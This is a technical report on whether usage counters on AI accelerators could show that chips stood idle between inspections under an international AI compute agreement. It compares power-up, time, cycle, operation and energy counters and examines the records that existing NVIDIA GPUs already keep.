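# Power-on and workload counters on AI chips as evidence that a chip was not used

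## What a usage counter would have to show

A usage counter is a number stored inside a chip that rises whenever the chip receives power or does work. It works like a car's odometer. Someone who reads the mileage on Monday and again on Friday knows how far the car went in between without having followed it. Governments that agree to limit AI computing could similarly use a counter to check that an AI chip stood idle between two inspections. The check works only if nobody can turn the counter back, and it has several other requirements that are easier to overlook.

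### A shipment of 1,000 accelerators

Suppose two states have such an agreement, and 1,000 accelerators leave site A in one of them. Two weeks later the crates arrive at site B, where inspectors keep watch. The owner declares that the chips stayed in their crates throughout the journey. The other state wants to know whether the chips did any computing on the way.

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Examples include NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, and Google's TPUs. Training a large model means turning data into a working system, and developers do this by connecting hundreds or thousands of accelerators and running them for weeks or months (Shavit 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*,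 consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect states to refuse limits on themselves unless they have proof that their rivals are holding back too, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage.

The most detailed text of such an agreement is a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Within 120 days, parties would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, so some chips would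 have to be moved. Each transfer requires 14 days' notice, inspectors may watch it, and the supervising body may demand records of who held the chips at every stage. Where inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, the chips must be off and continually verified to be off.

Two weeks is easily long enough to exceed the draft's limit on further training of existing models, which is 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, using 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' peak speed. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 2.8 hours, 10²³ in 28 hours and 10²⁴ in 11.7 days. A forbidden training run from scratch would be a tight fit, because reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would leave little more than two days to drive, unpack, install, network and repack the thousand chips.

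The detour would also be hard to spot by satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the shipment would draw about 1.3 megawatts. Satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

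### Three meanings of "not used"

The owner's declaration could mean that the chips never received power. This is the strictest claim, and it avoids the need to define what counts as work, because a chip without power cannot compute. But a technician who switches on a few boards to check for shipping damage would make the claim false. An inspector may also make it false, because reading a chip usually requires powering it up.

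A weaker claim is that the chips had power but did no work. It suits chips in a running server, since those chips have already been powered on. The parties have to agree on what counts as work, because a chip with power runs start-up checks, refreshes its memory and answers queries from the server even when it isn't helping to train anything.

Or the owner may claim only that the chips did too little work to matter. This claim is closest to the agreement's purpose, since the draft leaves training below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. But it has to be true of the whole shipment and over time. Spread over 1,000 chips, 10²² FLOP is 10¹⁹ each, which would look trivial on any single chip. Scher and Thiergart also warn that an operator could split one workload so that it looks like several. A few hours of computing in transit could be part of a run that began before the chips were packed.

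Proof that a chip never received power also proves the weaker claims, so an inspector who has it needs no further evidence. If the chip was powered on for some innocent reason, the inspector needs to know what it did while it was on, which a record of powered time alone cannot show.

### The inference from two readings

An inspector reads the counter at site A before the crates close and obtains C₁. At site B, on arrival, a second reading gives C₂. The parties have agreed on an allowance, written A (nothing to do with the site), for the rise that testing and the readings themselves may cause. The readings support non-use if

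C₂ − C₁ ≤ A

If a counter records powered time in hours and the check allows an increase of one hour, a chip that reads 18,204 at departure and 18,205 on arrival passes. If it reads 18,300 on arrival, it was powered for 96 hours, which somebody must explain. There may be an innocent explanation, because the reading proves that the chip was on but not what it did. A working counter never goes down on its own, so a reading below 18,204 means that the counter is faulty, that somebody has reset it, or that the number did not come from that counter.

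Inspectors would repeat this for all 1,000 chips and total the counter increases, because small increases across many chips can add up to a useful amount of computing. How large the allowance can be depends on how much work the chips could do within it.

One advantage of a usage counter is that it doesn't need to run while the chip is being shipped or stored. There is nothing to count while the chip has no power, so the counter only has to keep its last value. Active monitoring devices do have to keep running, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes batteries inside the chip's enclosure to power them.

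Evidence that chips were not used would also reduce the records their owner has to keep. Under Shavit's scheme, the owner shows that it did no forbidden training partly by accounting for the training it did do, which requires detailed transcripts. If the counters show that the chips were idle for two weeks, the owner needs no transcript for that period.

### How a reading gets from the chip to the inspector

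Accelerators contain two kinds of memory. Volatile memory is fast and normally holds running counts, but it loses its content when the power goes off. Non-volatile memory keeps its content without power, but it takes longer to write to, and common types wear out after many writes. A usage counter needs some non-volatile memory, because otherwise cutting the power would reset it to zero. O'Gara and colleagues use "monotonic counter" for a counter that can rise but never fall and that keeps its value while the chip is off.

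An accelerator runs commands sent by its host, the server that contains it, which has its own processor and operating system. A program on the host, called a driver, turns requests from other software into commands for the chip. The accelerator's firmware receives those commands. Firmware is built-in software that starts the chip and manages its basic functions, and it is stored in non-volatile memory on the chip or its circuit board.

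A counter reading usually passes through firmware, a driver and the host machine before an inspector sees it. The inspected party owns that machine, and whoever controls the host can make the inspector's screen show any number.

A digital signature closes that gap. The chip holds a secret number, its private key, and combines it with the reading to compute a second number, the signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the reading since. To rule out an old reading, the inspector first sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the reading. A valid signature does not show that the chip counted correctly, because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, even a trustworthy cryptographic module produces untrustworthy output when its input is corrupted.

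Designs for such meters exist on paper. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a log of the operations an accelerator has done since power-on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes counters that issue secure digital "receipts" for the calculations done.

### Six conditions

A small difference between two counter readings means the chip was idle only if six conditions hold. Each is listed below with an example of how it could fail.

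1. **Every route to useful work raises the counter.** A counter that covers only the units for multiplying tables of numbers stands still while the chip computes on its general arithmetic units.
2. **Nobody can lower the counter.** If the owner can set it back to C₁ before arrival, two weeks of computing leave a difference of zero.
3. **The counter belongs to this chip.** The inspector receives a perfectly genuine reading from an identical chip that spent the fortnight in a drawer.
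4. **The reading is authentic and fresh.** The host displays a number of its own, or passes on a reading that the chip produced before it left site A.
5. **The chip cannot work with the counter disabled.** An older version of the firmware, written before the counter existed, still starts the chip and runs it at full speed.
6. **The smallest use that escapes the record is harmless.** A counter that stores only completed hours may show no change after fifty minutes of work, in which 1,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

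With any of these failures, a chip could be used and its readings would still agree, so the readings alone cannot be used to check whether the conditions hold. Confidence in the conditions has to come from examining the chip's design, testing samples and keeping people away from the hardware.

Existing chips do not meet all six. They already have performance counters, which tally operations and data movement so that programmers can find faults and speed up their code, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates adapting these counters as the cheapest way to meter computing but the weakest against a determined opponent, because firmware interfaces give access to them and they were designed for debugging. Chip identity is another weakness. Scher and Thiergart judge that basic serial numbers would not withstand an adversary,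 and suggest giving each chip a private key or an identifier derived from its physical variations.

How strictly the conditions must hold depends on whom the inspector expects to face. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, and that may have government hackers. Against such a party, a counter must resist more skilled tampering than an ordinary data-centre technician could manage, but it need not be perfect as long as the risk of discovery is high enough to deter cheating.

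### Seals, escorts and hidden chips

Inspectors can follow a shipment by older methods, such as putting tamper-evident seals on the crates, pointing cameras at them, or sending someone along. Scher and Thiergart add that chips are visibly not in operation when they are outside server racks and have no cooling or network equipment, for example when they are stacked on a table. These methods work only as long as a person or camera is watching or the seals stay intact.

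Seals sometimes break because a customs officer cuts one or a forklift hits a crate. A broken seal can show that the crate was opened, but not what happened afterwards. The counter still covers the whole interval because it needs only a reading at each end. This would be useful for the emergency transfers in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where the owner moves chips first and notifies the supervising body as soon as practicable. Storage raises the same problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers how to verify that a chip warehouse is not secretly a data centre, and proposes a minimum holding period so that a site cannot always claim that the chips an inspector asks for have just been shipped out. A counter reading at the chips' next stop would make that claim less useful to a site that was cheating.

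The counter also depends on the seals. Several of the six conditions are much easier to believe if nobody had two weeks alone with the hardware, and an intact seal is evidence that nobody did. Some chips will arrive broken and give no second reading, leaving only the seal and the custody records as evidence. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to check such agreements, finds none of them foolproof, and recommends combining methods whose weaknesses differ.

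Seals and counters on declared chips provide no evidence about undeclared ones. If the owner keeps another thousand accelerators in an unlisted building, the forbidden training run can go ahead there even if every counter on the declared chips is accurate. The number of undeclared chips could be large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Locating them takes sales records, satellite images, informants and customs data.

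## What to count: power-ups, hours, clock cycles, operations or energy

A counter is complete if it meets the first of the six conditions, which is that every route to useful work raises the counter. Whether it does depends mainly on what it counts. No chip can compute without power, so a count of power-ups or hours covers every kind of computation, while a count of operations covers only the kinds its designers included. Counting operations would match the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets its limits in FLOP, but an inspector needs to know how much work a chip did only if the agreement allows some use.

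### Power-ups

Chips usually contain a power-on reset circuit, which keeps the rest of the chip from running until the supply voltage is steady and then sends a signal to start. A power-up counter adds one each time it receives that signal, and it needs no clock and takes no measurements.

An inspector can easily work out how much a power-up counter should rise between two readings. Suppose the counter reads 412 at site A, and the inspector then watches the chip lose power. Reading the counter at site B requires switching the chip on again, so the count should be 413. If it is 414, somebody switched the chip on in between, but the count doesn't show for how long. It could have been anything from a ten-second check to thirteen days of training.

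The inspector has to see the chip lose power after the first reading. Otherwise the owner could keep it running until just before the second reading, and the count would be the same as if it had stayed off. The counter also has to be connected to the power supply that feeds the computing units. A board may have several supplies, and if the counter is on one that feeds only the management circuits and never goes off, the owner can switch the computing units on and off without changing the count. A loose connector can inflate the count by producing several power-ups in a second, which is annoying but harmless.

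The simplest version is a single bit of fuse memory that changes at the first power-up after sealing. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, describes two kinds of fuse. An eFuse is a thin strip of metal or silicon that breaks when an applied voltage moves its atoms. An antifuse blocks current at first and conducts once programmed.

The inspector's own power-up at site B would also blow the fuse, so the start-up circuit must first read the bit and save the old value for the inspector. It must then finish blowing the fuse before the computing units start. Blowing a fuse takes a higher voltage than the chip's logic normally uses, and without that voltage the fuse would stay intact. The circuit must therefore check that the fuse has blown and keep the computing units off if it hasn't. Each sealed journey uses up at least one fuse, so the chip needs a supply of them.

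A broken eFuse looks different from an intact one under an electron microscope, whereas an antifuse is hard even to find. *Defense-in-Depth* treats the visibility of eFuses as a weakness because it discusses fuses that store secret keys. A usage record isn't secret, so visibility is an advantage: a laboratory could open a few chips from the shipment and check their fuses without trusting the chips' electronics.

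People who try to detect used chips resold as new have a similar problem. Some proposed sensors record use in antifuse memory. According to *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* (2015), these sensors can register short periods of use, but the size of the memory limits their accuracy. A single bit can show an inspector whether the chip has ever been switched on, but nothing about what happened afterwards.

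### Powered time

A time counter has an oscillator that produces regular pulses and a circuit that counts them while the chip has power. It records time spent on any kind of work, except in sessions too short to complete a tick. It also rises when the chip is idle, so two idle weeks in a running server add 336 hours, the same as two weeks of training.

A time counter is accurate only if its clock is. Accelerators commonly take a slow, steady signal from a crystal on the circuit board and multiply its frequency inside the chip to reach their operating speed. If the time counter depends on that outside signal, anyone with access to the board can influence the count. If the clock ran at half speed, the counter would record 96 hours of use as 48. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about real-time clocks, which someone might slow down or speed up by changing the surrounding conditions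 or interfering with the power supply.

If the computing units run at a fixed multiple of the same clock signal, slowing the clock also slows them, so the chip does less work in the hours that go unrecorded. This protection fails if the owner can raise the multiple. Even then, 96 hours of use recorded as 48 would be far above an allowance of one hour. To hide all 96 hours under that allowance, the owner would have to slow the clock to about a hundredth of its proper speed.

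The chip could detect such a large change with a second oscillator built from its own transistors, and then refuse to compute. These oscillators drift with temperature and voltage, but one that is wrong by 20 per cent can still reveal a crystal running a hundred times too slowly.

A stopped clock is more serious, because the chip could work for two weeks without its time counter increasing. A power-up counter needs no clock, so it would still show that somebody had switched the chip on. The two counters therefore work well together, recording that the chip was on and for how long.

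### Clock cycles

A cycle counter counts the ticks of the clock that drives the computing units. The owner gains nothing by slowing that clock, because the work slows by the same proportion. The clock's speed also changes in normal use. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, an NVIDIA study by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), reports that an H100's clock moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz during one long matrix multiplication, as the chip managed its heat and power. A cycle counter follows these changes, while a time counter would count every second the same.

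A clock-cycle counter is hard to place because chips save power by stopping the clock in idle parts. An H100 has 132 similar processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and a counter inside one of them can stop while the other 131 are working. A counter on the main clock avoids this, but it keeps rising when all 132 are idle, so it effectively counts time in very small steps. Showing that a powered chip did no work requires a separate counter of active cycles in every processor, and start-up checks would still raise those counters a little.

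The inspector also needs the total number of cycles, because percentages can mislead. Monitoring software typically reports the share of cycles in which a unit was busy, and that share depends on how fast the clock ran while the unit was idle. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two such measures on an H100 with a detailed profiler's results for three test applications. The raw values were off by an average of 28.35 and 8.74 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed reduced the average errors to 2.31 and 0.95 points.

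A total can also set a ceiling on the work done. By Pedersen and colleagues' figures, the matrix units of an H100 can do at most about 1.08 million 8-bit FLOP per cycle. If they were active for fewer than 9.2 trillion cycles, they can't have done 10¹⁹ FLOP, each chip's share if 1,000 chips split 10²² FLOP equally. The inspector can establish this without knowing what program ran or which number format it used.

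### Arithmetic operations and bytes moved

The hardware counts operations by registering each arithmetic instruction and adding the number of operations it performs to a total. This is complicated because "one FLOP" has no single meaning inside a chip.

Operation counts are ambiguous even for the most common instruction in AI work, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers normally count this as two operations, but it could also be counted as one. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing with AI chips, reports that an earlier draft mixed the two conventions until an independent review found the mistake. If an agreement didn't specify the convention, its limits would be uncertain by a factor of two.

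Operations also differ in precision, the number of bits used for each number. An H100's matrix units can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the machine time allowed by a fixed FLOP limit depends on the format. Software can also change the format before the work reaches the hardware. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) describes doing 64-bit arithmetic on 8-bit units, which turns one operation in the program into several on the chip. Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's library may send work in one format to units meant for another.

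Multiplications by zero also complicate an operation count. Matrix units work on tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. If the tiles are 128 columns wide, a table with 130 columns needs two of them, and the chip does the arithmetic for 256 columns. For large tables whose dimensions were multiples of 128, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2 to 3 per cent extra operations and a maximum of about 9 per cent. For small tables, the excess could be more than 50 per cent. Some chips do fewer operations when a table contains zeros in a suitable pattern, because they skip them. The agreement would have to specify whether a skipped multiplication counts.

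Most of these problems only make the count too high or hard to compare. Errors that leave work out are more dangerous for proving zero use, because they can make a used chip look unused. A counter that records only floating-point operations misses integer arithmetic, which AI models can also use. A counter on the matrix units misses work done on the general arithmetic units. Pedersen and colleagues consider that second omission negligible, because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 per cent of the operations in a typical layer of a language model.

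Their figure applies to users who want their programs to run fast, but an owner who wants to hide work can choose slower units. According to the specifications in the same study, the general units of an H100 can do about 67 trillion FLOP per second, roughly one-fifteenth of what the matrix units can do with 16-bit numbers. With their general units running at half their top speed, 1,000 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in three and a half days, so they could cross the draft's monitoring threshold during the journey without raising a matrix-unit counter.

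The owner's software cannot replace a hardware count. In one training job on 288 GPUs, the software put the chips at 54.27 per cent of their peak speed, while the hardware counters showed 25.58 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues traced the difference to an unintentional error in a formula, which assumed parts of the model were four times as wide as they were and so overstated the number of operations about threefold.

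Bytes moved are easier to define, because a counter on the connection to the chip's main memory records data going in and out, whatever its format and whichever unit uses it. Training a large model moves a great deal of data, because the model doesn't fit in the small, fast memory beside the computing units. On NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the largest shared part of that fast memory holds 40 megabytes. Work that fits inside it could go on for hours with little traffic to main memory. But a chip that clears its main memory at start-up moves tens of gigabytes without doing anything useful. Counting several quantities leaves fewer gaps than counting any one of them, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure meters should cover several, including memory transfers, data sent off the chip, arithmetic operations, all instructions and use of the matrix units.

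### Energy

Every computation uses energy, so an energy counter should register every computation. It measures current and voltage, multiplies them to get power, and adds up the power over time. In newer NVIDIA GPUs, the current passes through a small resistor on the circuit board, and a sensor measures the voltage across it.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) reported the most extensive test of these sensors in *Part-time Power Measurements*. They ran a program that switched repeatedly between heavy work and idleness on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, and compared the readings with an external meter on the cards they had physical access to. NVIDIA documented the sensors as accurate to within 5 watts, but they found that the error was proportional to the power drawn, usually within about 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip.

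Timing caused larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor's reading covered only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. When the load on an A100 switched on and off in a 100-millisecond rhythm, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent. Adding short delays between runs shifted the work relative to the sensor's timing and brought the standard deviation below 5 per cent. Users can't control when the sampling starts, so they couldn't reliably hide work in the unsampled gaps.

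The software that reads a chip's power sensor can add errors. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) compared readings from NVIDIA's command-line tool with those from a calibrated external meter while training 500 neural networks on one GPU of a four-H100 server. The correlation was only 0.64 for single passes through the training data, but 0.99 for whole training runs. The tool had delivered too few samples during many of the short passes. In a smaller follow-up experiment, reading the sensor through NVIDIA's underlying software library gave a correlation of 0.99 for single passes too. Even a high correlation doesn't show that readings are accurate, because a sensor that always showed half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

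Energy readings also depend on where the sensor is. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, studied AMD accelerators whose energy counters update every millisecond. On the Frontier supercomputer, they found that power calculated from these counters was about 9 per cent below the readings of sensors on the server board, and they attribute the gap to energy lost in voltage conversion between the two points. On another system, a network card shared the power supply of some accelerators and added a constant 30 watts to their board readings. Over two weeks that adds up to 10 kilowatt-hours, as much as one of those accelerators uses in 18 hours at its power limit.

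An external meter on the server's cable has this problem on a larger scale. When idle, the server used by Kocher and colleagues drew 783 watts that its built-in sensors didn't account for, which is more than an H100 draws at full load. External meters can be more accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

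None of these errors would hide two weeks of training. An H100 running at 700 watts for 96 hours uses 67 kilowatt-hours, and a sensor that is wrong by 5 or even 30 per cent would still show most of that. A dead sensor is a bigger problem because its reading looks the same as an idle chip's. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of the energy cost of training, guards against this by recording the source of every energy figure and never accepting zero as a measurement. An inspector could likewise check that the counter rises during the reading itself. Someone could also tamper with the measuring resistor, since it is a separate part on the board. Overclocking enthusiasts have altered these resistors to let their cards draw more than the rated power.

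Energy is a poor guide to the amount of work. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for AI workloads, uses measurements from an A100 in which a 16-bit operation takes 0.70 picojoules on the matrix units and 12.97 on the general units. Fetching one byte from main memory takes 104.88 picojoules. The same kilowatt-hour can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations. This difference does help the inspector if an owner moves work to the general units to avoid an operation counter, because each operation would then use more than eighteen times as much energy.

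### Zero use and limited use

The draft agreement needs both kinds of evidence because some chips would be off and others in use. Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to continue, so inspectors would have to check that the chips running them did only permitted work.

For chips that should be off, an operation counter is harder for an inspector to check than a power-up counter. A zero on an operation counter is convincing only if the counter covers every arithmetic unit, number format and type of instruction, and the inspector would have to confirm this again for each new chip design. With a power-up counter, the inspector has to confirm only that the computing units can't start without raising the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip FLOP metering as still needing research and development, with no working prototype, but an agreement on idle chips wouldn't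 have to wait for it.

Operation counters also tend to err by missing some operations, which makes a working chip look idle. Power-up and time counters more often raise false suspicion, which the owner then has a chance to answer. False alarms are still a problem, because inspectors who hear the same excuse at every delivery may stop investigating it.

When some use is allowed, a time counter helps little, and inspectors have to compare the recorded work with the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose doing this with power sensors outside the chips. Signs of hidden work would include declared tasks running unusually slowly and chips using more power than those tasks need.

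The comparison could also use work counters. In 151 runs on A100s and H100s, *TokenJoule* predicted memory traffic and matrix operations from workload details, with an average error of 3.3 per cent on the A100 and 6.6 per cent on the H100. This is good for ordinary engineering, but 6.6 per cent of two weeks is 22 hours, long enough for 1,000 H100s to do nearly 8 × 10²² FLOP. Errors may partly cancel over many runs, but the inspector couldn't assume this when the owner chooses the runs. Neither method identifies the purpose of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

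### Does powered time penalise testing?

Any test sets the bit in a one-bit record permanently, so an owner could fairly object that the record doesn't distinguish a technician's test from a secret training run. A time counter also counts both, but the hours limit how much work the chip could have done.

Suppose a technician checks 20 of the 1,000 chips for shipping damage and leaves each one on for half an hour, for a total of 10 chip-hours. At the speed assumed for the shipment, 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours, so the test would have contributed less than half a per cent of that even if the chips had been training the whole time. The parties could allow for such a test in advance.

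Longer tests are harder to accommodate. If the owner runs all 1,000 chips at full load for a day to find faulty ones, the chips could do 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Operation and energy counters wouldn't reliably distinguish this from training, because a full-load test raises them much as training does. The practical solution is to run such tests before the first reading or after the second. If a test has to happen between the readings, an inspector can attend and take extra readings before and after it.

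The table compares the five quantities on completeness.

| Quantity | Useful work that may leave it unchanged | Harmless events that raise it | Is it complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-ups | Work in a session that began before the first reading | Damage checks, an unstable supply, the inspection itself | Yes, if the inspector sees the chip lose power and the counter watches the right supply |
| Powered time | Sessions shorter than one tick, or any work while the clock is stopped | Tests, idling in a running server | Yes, apart from very short sessions, if nobody can stop or greatly slow the clock |
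| Clock cycles | Work in parts of the chip without a counter | Start-up checks, and idling if the counter is on the main clock | Only if the counters cover every computing unit |
| Operations and bytes moved | Work in formats or units left out of the count, or work that stays in on-chip memory | Start-up checks, clearing memory | Only if the counters cover every unit, format and instruction type |
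| Energy | Work while the sensor is dead or altered, or between its samples | Idling, other parts on the same supply | Yes in principle, but only with a working, protected sensor |

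## What current AI accelerators already record

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already contain something close to an hour meter. They also count memory errors, energy use and the activity of individual programs, and other manufacturers' accelerators keep similar records. Engineers added these counters so that customers could find faults, manage heat and divide costs among users. The engineers had no reason to protect the counters from an owner who wants to falsify the readings. Many of the counters also reset to zero during normal use.

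### NVIDIA's black-box clock

NVIDIA's boards carry a small non-volatile memory called the InfoROM, which holds identity data, settings and a few lifetime records. One part, the "black box" (BBX), includes the total time the GPU has had its driver loaded. Host software can read it through NVIDIA's management library, NVML, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log*, NVML gained a call for this total between versions 590 and 595. The black box itself is older, because NVIDIA lists a call for the time of its last flush under both version 535 and version 545.

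While the driver is loaded, a running count of seconds of use is kept in working memory. From time to time, a flush copies the black-box data, including this count, into the InfoROM, where it survives without power. When an inspector or anyone else runs a query, the driver passes the total through the library to the program that made the query.

NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the library's reference page, lists the call as supported on all products with an InfoROM, a kind of on-board memory, although a device can still return a "not supported" error. NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, a page for Python programmers, traces the InfoROM back to the Fermi generation of 2010. In practice the call covers fewer chips, because it needs a recent driver and recent drivers no longer support the oldest GPUs.

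The time call returns a single whole number of seconds, as NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) shows. At 32 bits, the number would take 136 years to overflow, so overflow can't explain a fall in it. The record has no field for a signature, the chip's identity or the inspector's random number. Some of these chips can already sign statements about themselves. The library can separately fetch a signed attestation report from GPUs that support confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's owner.

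Several facts that an inspector needs are missing from NVIDIA's entries for the call and its result:

- how often the flush happens, and whether unloading the driver triggers one
- whether the total includes the seconds since the last flush
- whether the host's driver or the GPU's own firmware does the counting

NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi describes the figure as the time "stored in the BBX", which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the tool reports the last flushed value.

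Inspectors could answer the first two questions by experiment. They would take a sample GPU, read the total, wait a minute, and check whether it had risen by 60. Then they would load the driver for a known time, cut the power, restart, and see how many seconds were missing from the total. Repeating this with different times would reveal the flush interval. They would have to measure it again for new driver and firmware versions, since NVIDIA hasn't promised in those entries to keep it the same.

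The query for the last flush gives the flush's start time and its duration in microseconds, but only for the current run. NVIDIA's open driver code specifies a "not ready" error if the black box has not yet flushed. An inspector who has just switched on a chip at site B therefore can't use this query to find out when the last flush before arrival happened.

### A reading at each end of the journey

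Suppose the counter on one of the 1,000 GPUs shows 40,000,000 seconds at site A, or about 463 days with the driver loaded, and 40,000,240 seconds at site B. The inspections themselves may account for the whole four-minute difference. They would if the driver stayed loaded for 90 seconds after the first reading and had been loaded for 150 seconds before the second. Inspectors should time both sessions with their own watches so that they don't have to guess how much time the inspections added.

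Even if all 1,000 chips had spent those four minutes training at the speed assumed for the shipment, they would have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 2.4 per cent of the draft agreement's monitoring threshold. Recording time in seconds is precise enough for this check.

The chip may have been powered for more of the fortnight than the recorded 240 seconds, because the clock counts only time with the driver loaded. A GPU can draw power in a running server with no driver loaded, and this adds nothing to the total. The GPU would usually be idle during that time, because customers' programs reach it through the driver. But independent open-source drivers for NVIDIA GPUs exist, and NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of its own driver. If the host's driver keeps the count, work done under a different or altered driver could leave the total at 40,000,000.

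A loss of power before a flush would also erase whatever the running count had gained since the last flush, and each further loss of power could erase as much again. Without knowing the flush interval, the inspector can't put a limit on the missing time. Ordinary crashes and tripped fuses would erase seconds too, so an honest owner's chips would tend to record slightly too little time.

The driver's behaviour also complicates readings from chips in running servers. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has turned on "persistence mode", which keeps it loaded. Over two idle weeks, the total would rise by 1,209,600 seconds on a server with persistence mode on, but might rise only by the few seconds that each monitoring query takes on a server with it off. The setting returns to off whenever the server restarts.

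### How well the InfoROM protects the number

Because the total is stored on the board, inspectors could move the board to their own server, install a driver they trust, and read the total there. The owner's host then cannot falsify the reading, which is an advantage over a log kept on the owner's server. This would work with boards already in use.

It doesn't protect the number during the two weeks in between. The InfoROM is flash memory, whose bits can change in both directions, unlike those in fuse memory. NVIDIA's reference entries describe how to read the time total and give no command for lowering it. A customer therefore can't reset it by typing the wrong command, but this doesn't show that someone with access to the board couldn't alter the memory. The inspector would need evidence of write protection from NVIDIA or a laboratory.

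The library can check the InfoROM against its checksums, which are short numbers computed from the memory's contents. If the contents change by accident, the checksum no longer matches. But an ordinary checksum has no secret key, so anyone who changes the contents deliberately can compute a matching one. NVIDIA also offers a checksum for comparing the settings of two GPUs. It covers the power and memory-error settings, but NVIDIA doesn't list the black box among the data covered.

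The InfoROM can also be damaged by accident. In *WARNING*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of an RTX A5000 less than six months old reported that a message about a corrupt InfoROM had appeared during a machine-learning job. Restarting the computer and reinstalling the driver didn't help, and the supplier eventually replaced the board. If this happened to a GPU in the shipment, the inspector might be unable to rely on its second reading and would then have to use the seals and custody records, as for a broken chip.

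The InfoROM and the printed serial number belong to the board, not the chip. If a workshop moved a GPU to another board, its usage history would stay with the old board. This is delicate work on a modern accelerator, and seals or close examination might reveal it, but the time total alone would not.

### Lifetime memory errors

Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can correct one wrong bit and detect two. NVIDIA GPUs keep two sets of error counts: "volatile" counts, which reset to zero whenever the driver loads, and "aggregate" counts, which persist for the GPU's lifetime.

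According to NVIDIA's current manual, nobody can use the command for clearing error counts to reset the aggregate (lifetime) counts on GPUs of the Ampere generation or later, which include the A100 and H100. ManagedCuda's *Class NvmlNativeMethods*, the reference for a third-party programming library, reproduces an older NVIDIA description without this restriction, in which anyone with administrator rights can set the counts to zero. On Ampere and later chips, the lifetime error count is closer to an odometer than most of NVIDIA's other records, at least against someone using NVIDIA's own tools.

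A rise in the memory error count shows that the memory was on, since hardware can't detect errors without power, but healthy memory can run for weeks without an error. Suppose a chip in use has one error every 60 days on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of none in two weeks of heavy use is 79 per cent, so an unchanged count on one chip is hardly evidence that the chip was not used.

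A whole shipment would give a clearer result. If all 1,000 chips worked for the fortnight at that error rate, inspectors would expect about 233 new errors, and finding none would be strange. But if only ten chips worked, they would expect 2.3 errors and find none about one time in ten. The real rate varies between chips, and a few faulty ones may produce most of the errors, so inspectors would need an error history for the same boards before they could use this calculation. An administrator can also switch ECC off on many GPUs. After a restart, the count then leaves out any errors the hardware no longer checks for.

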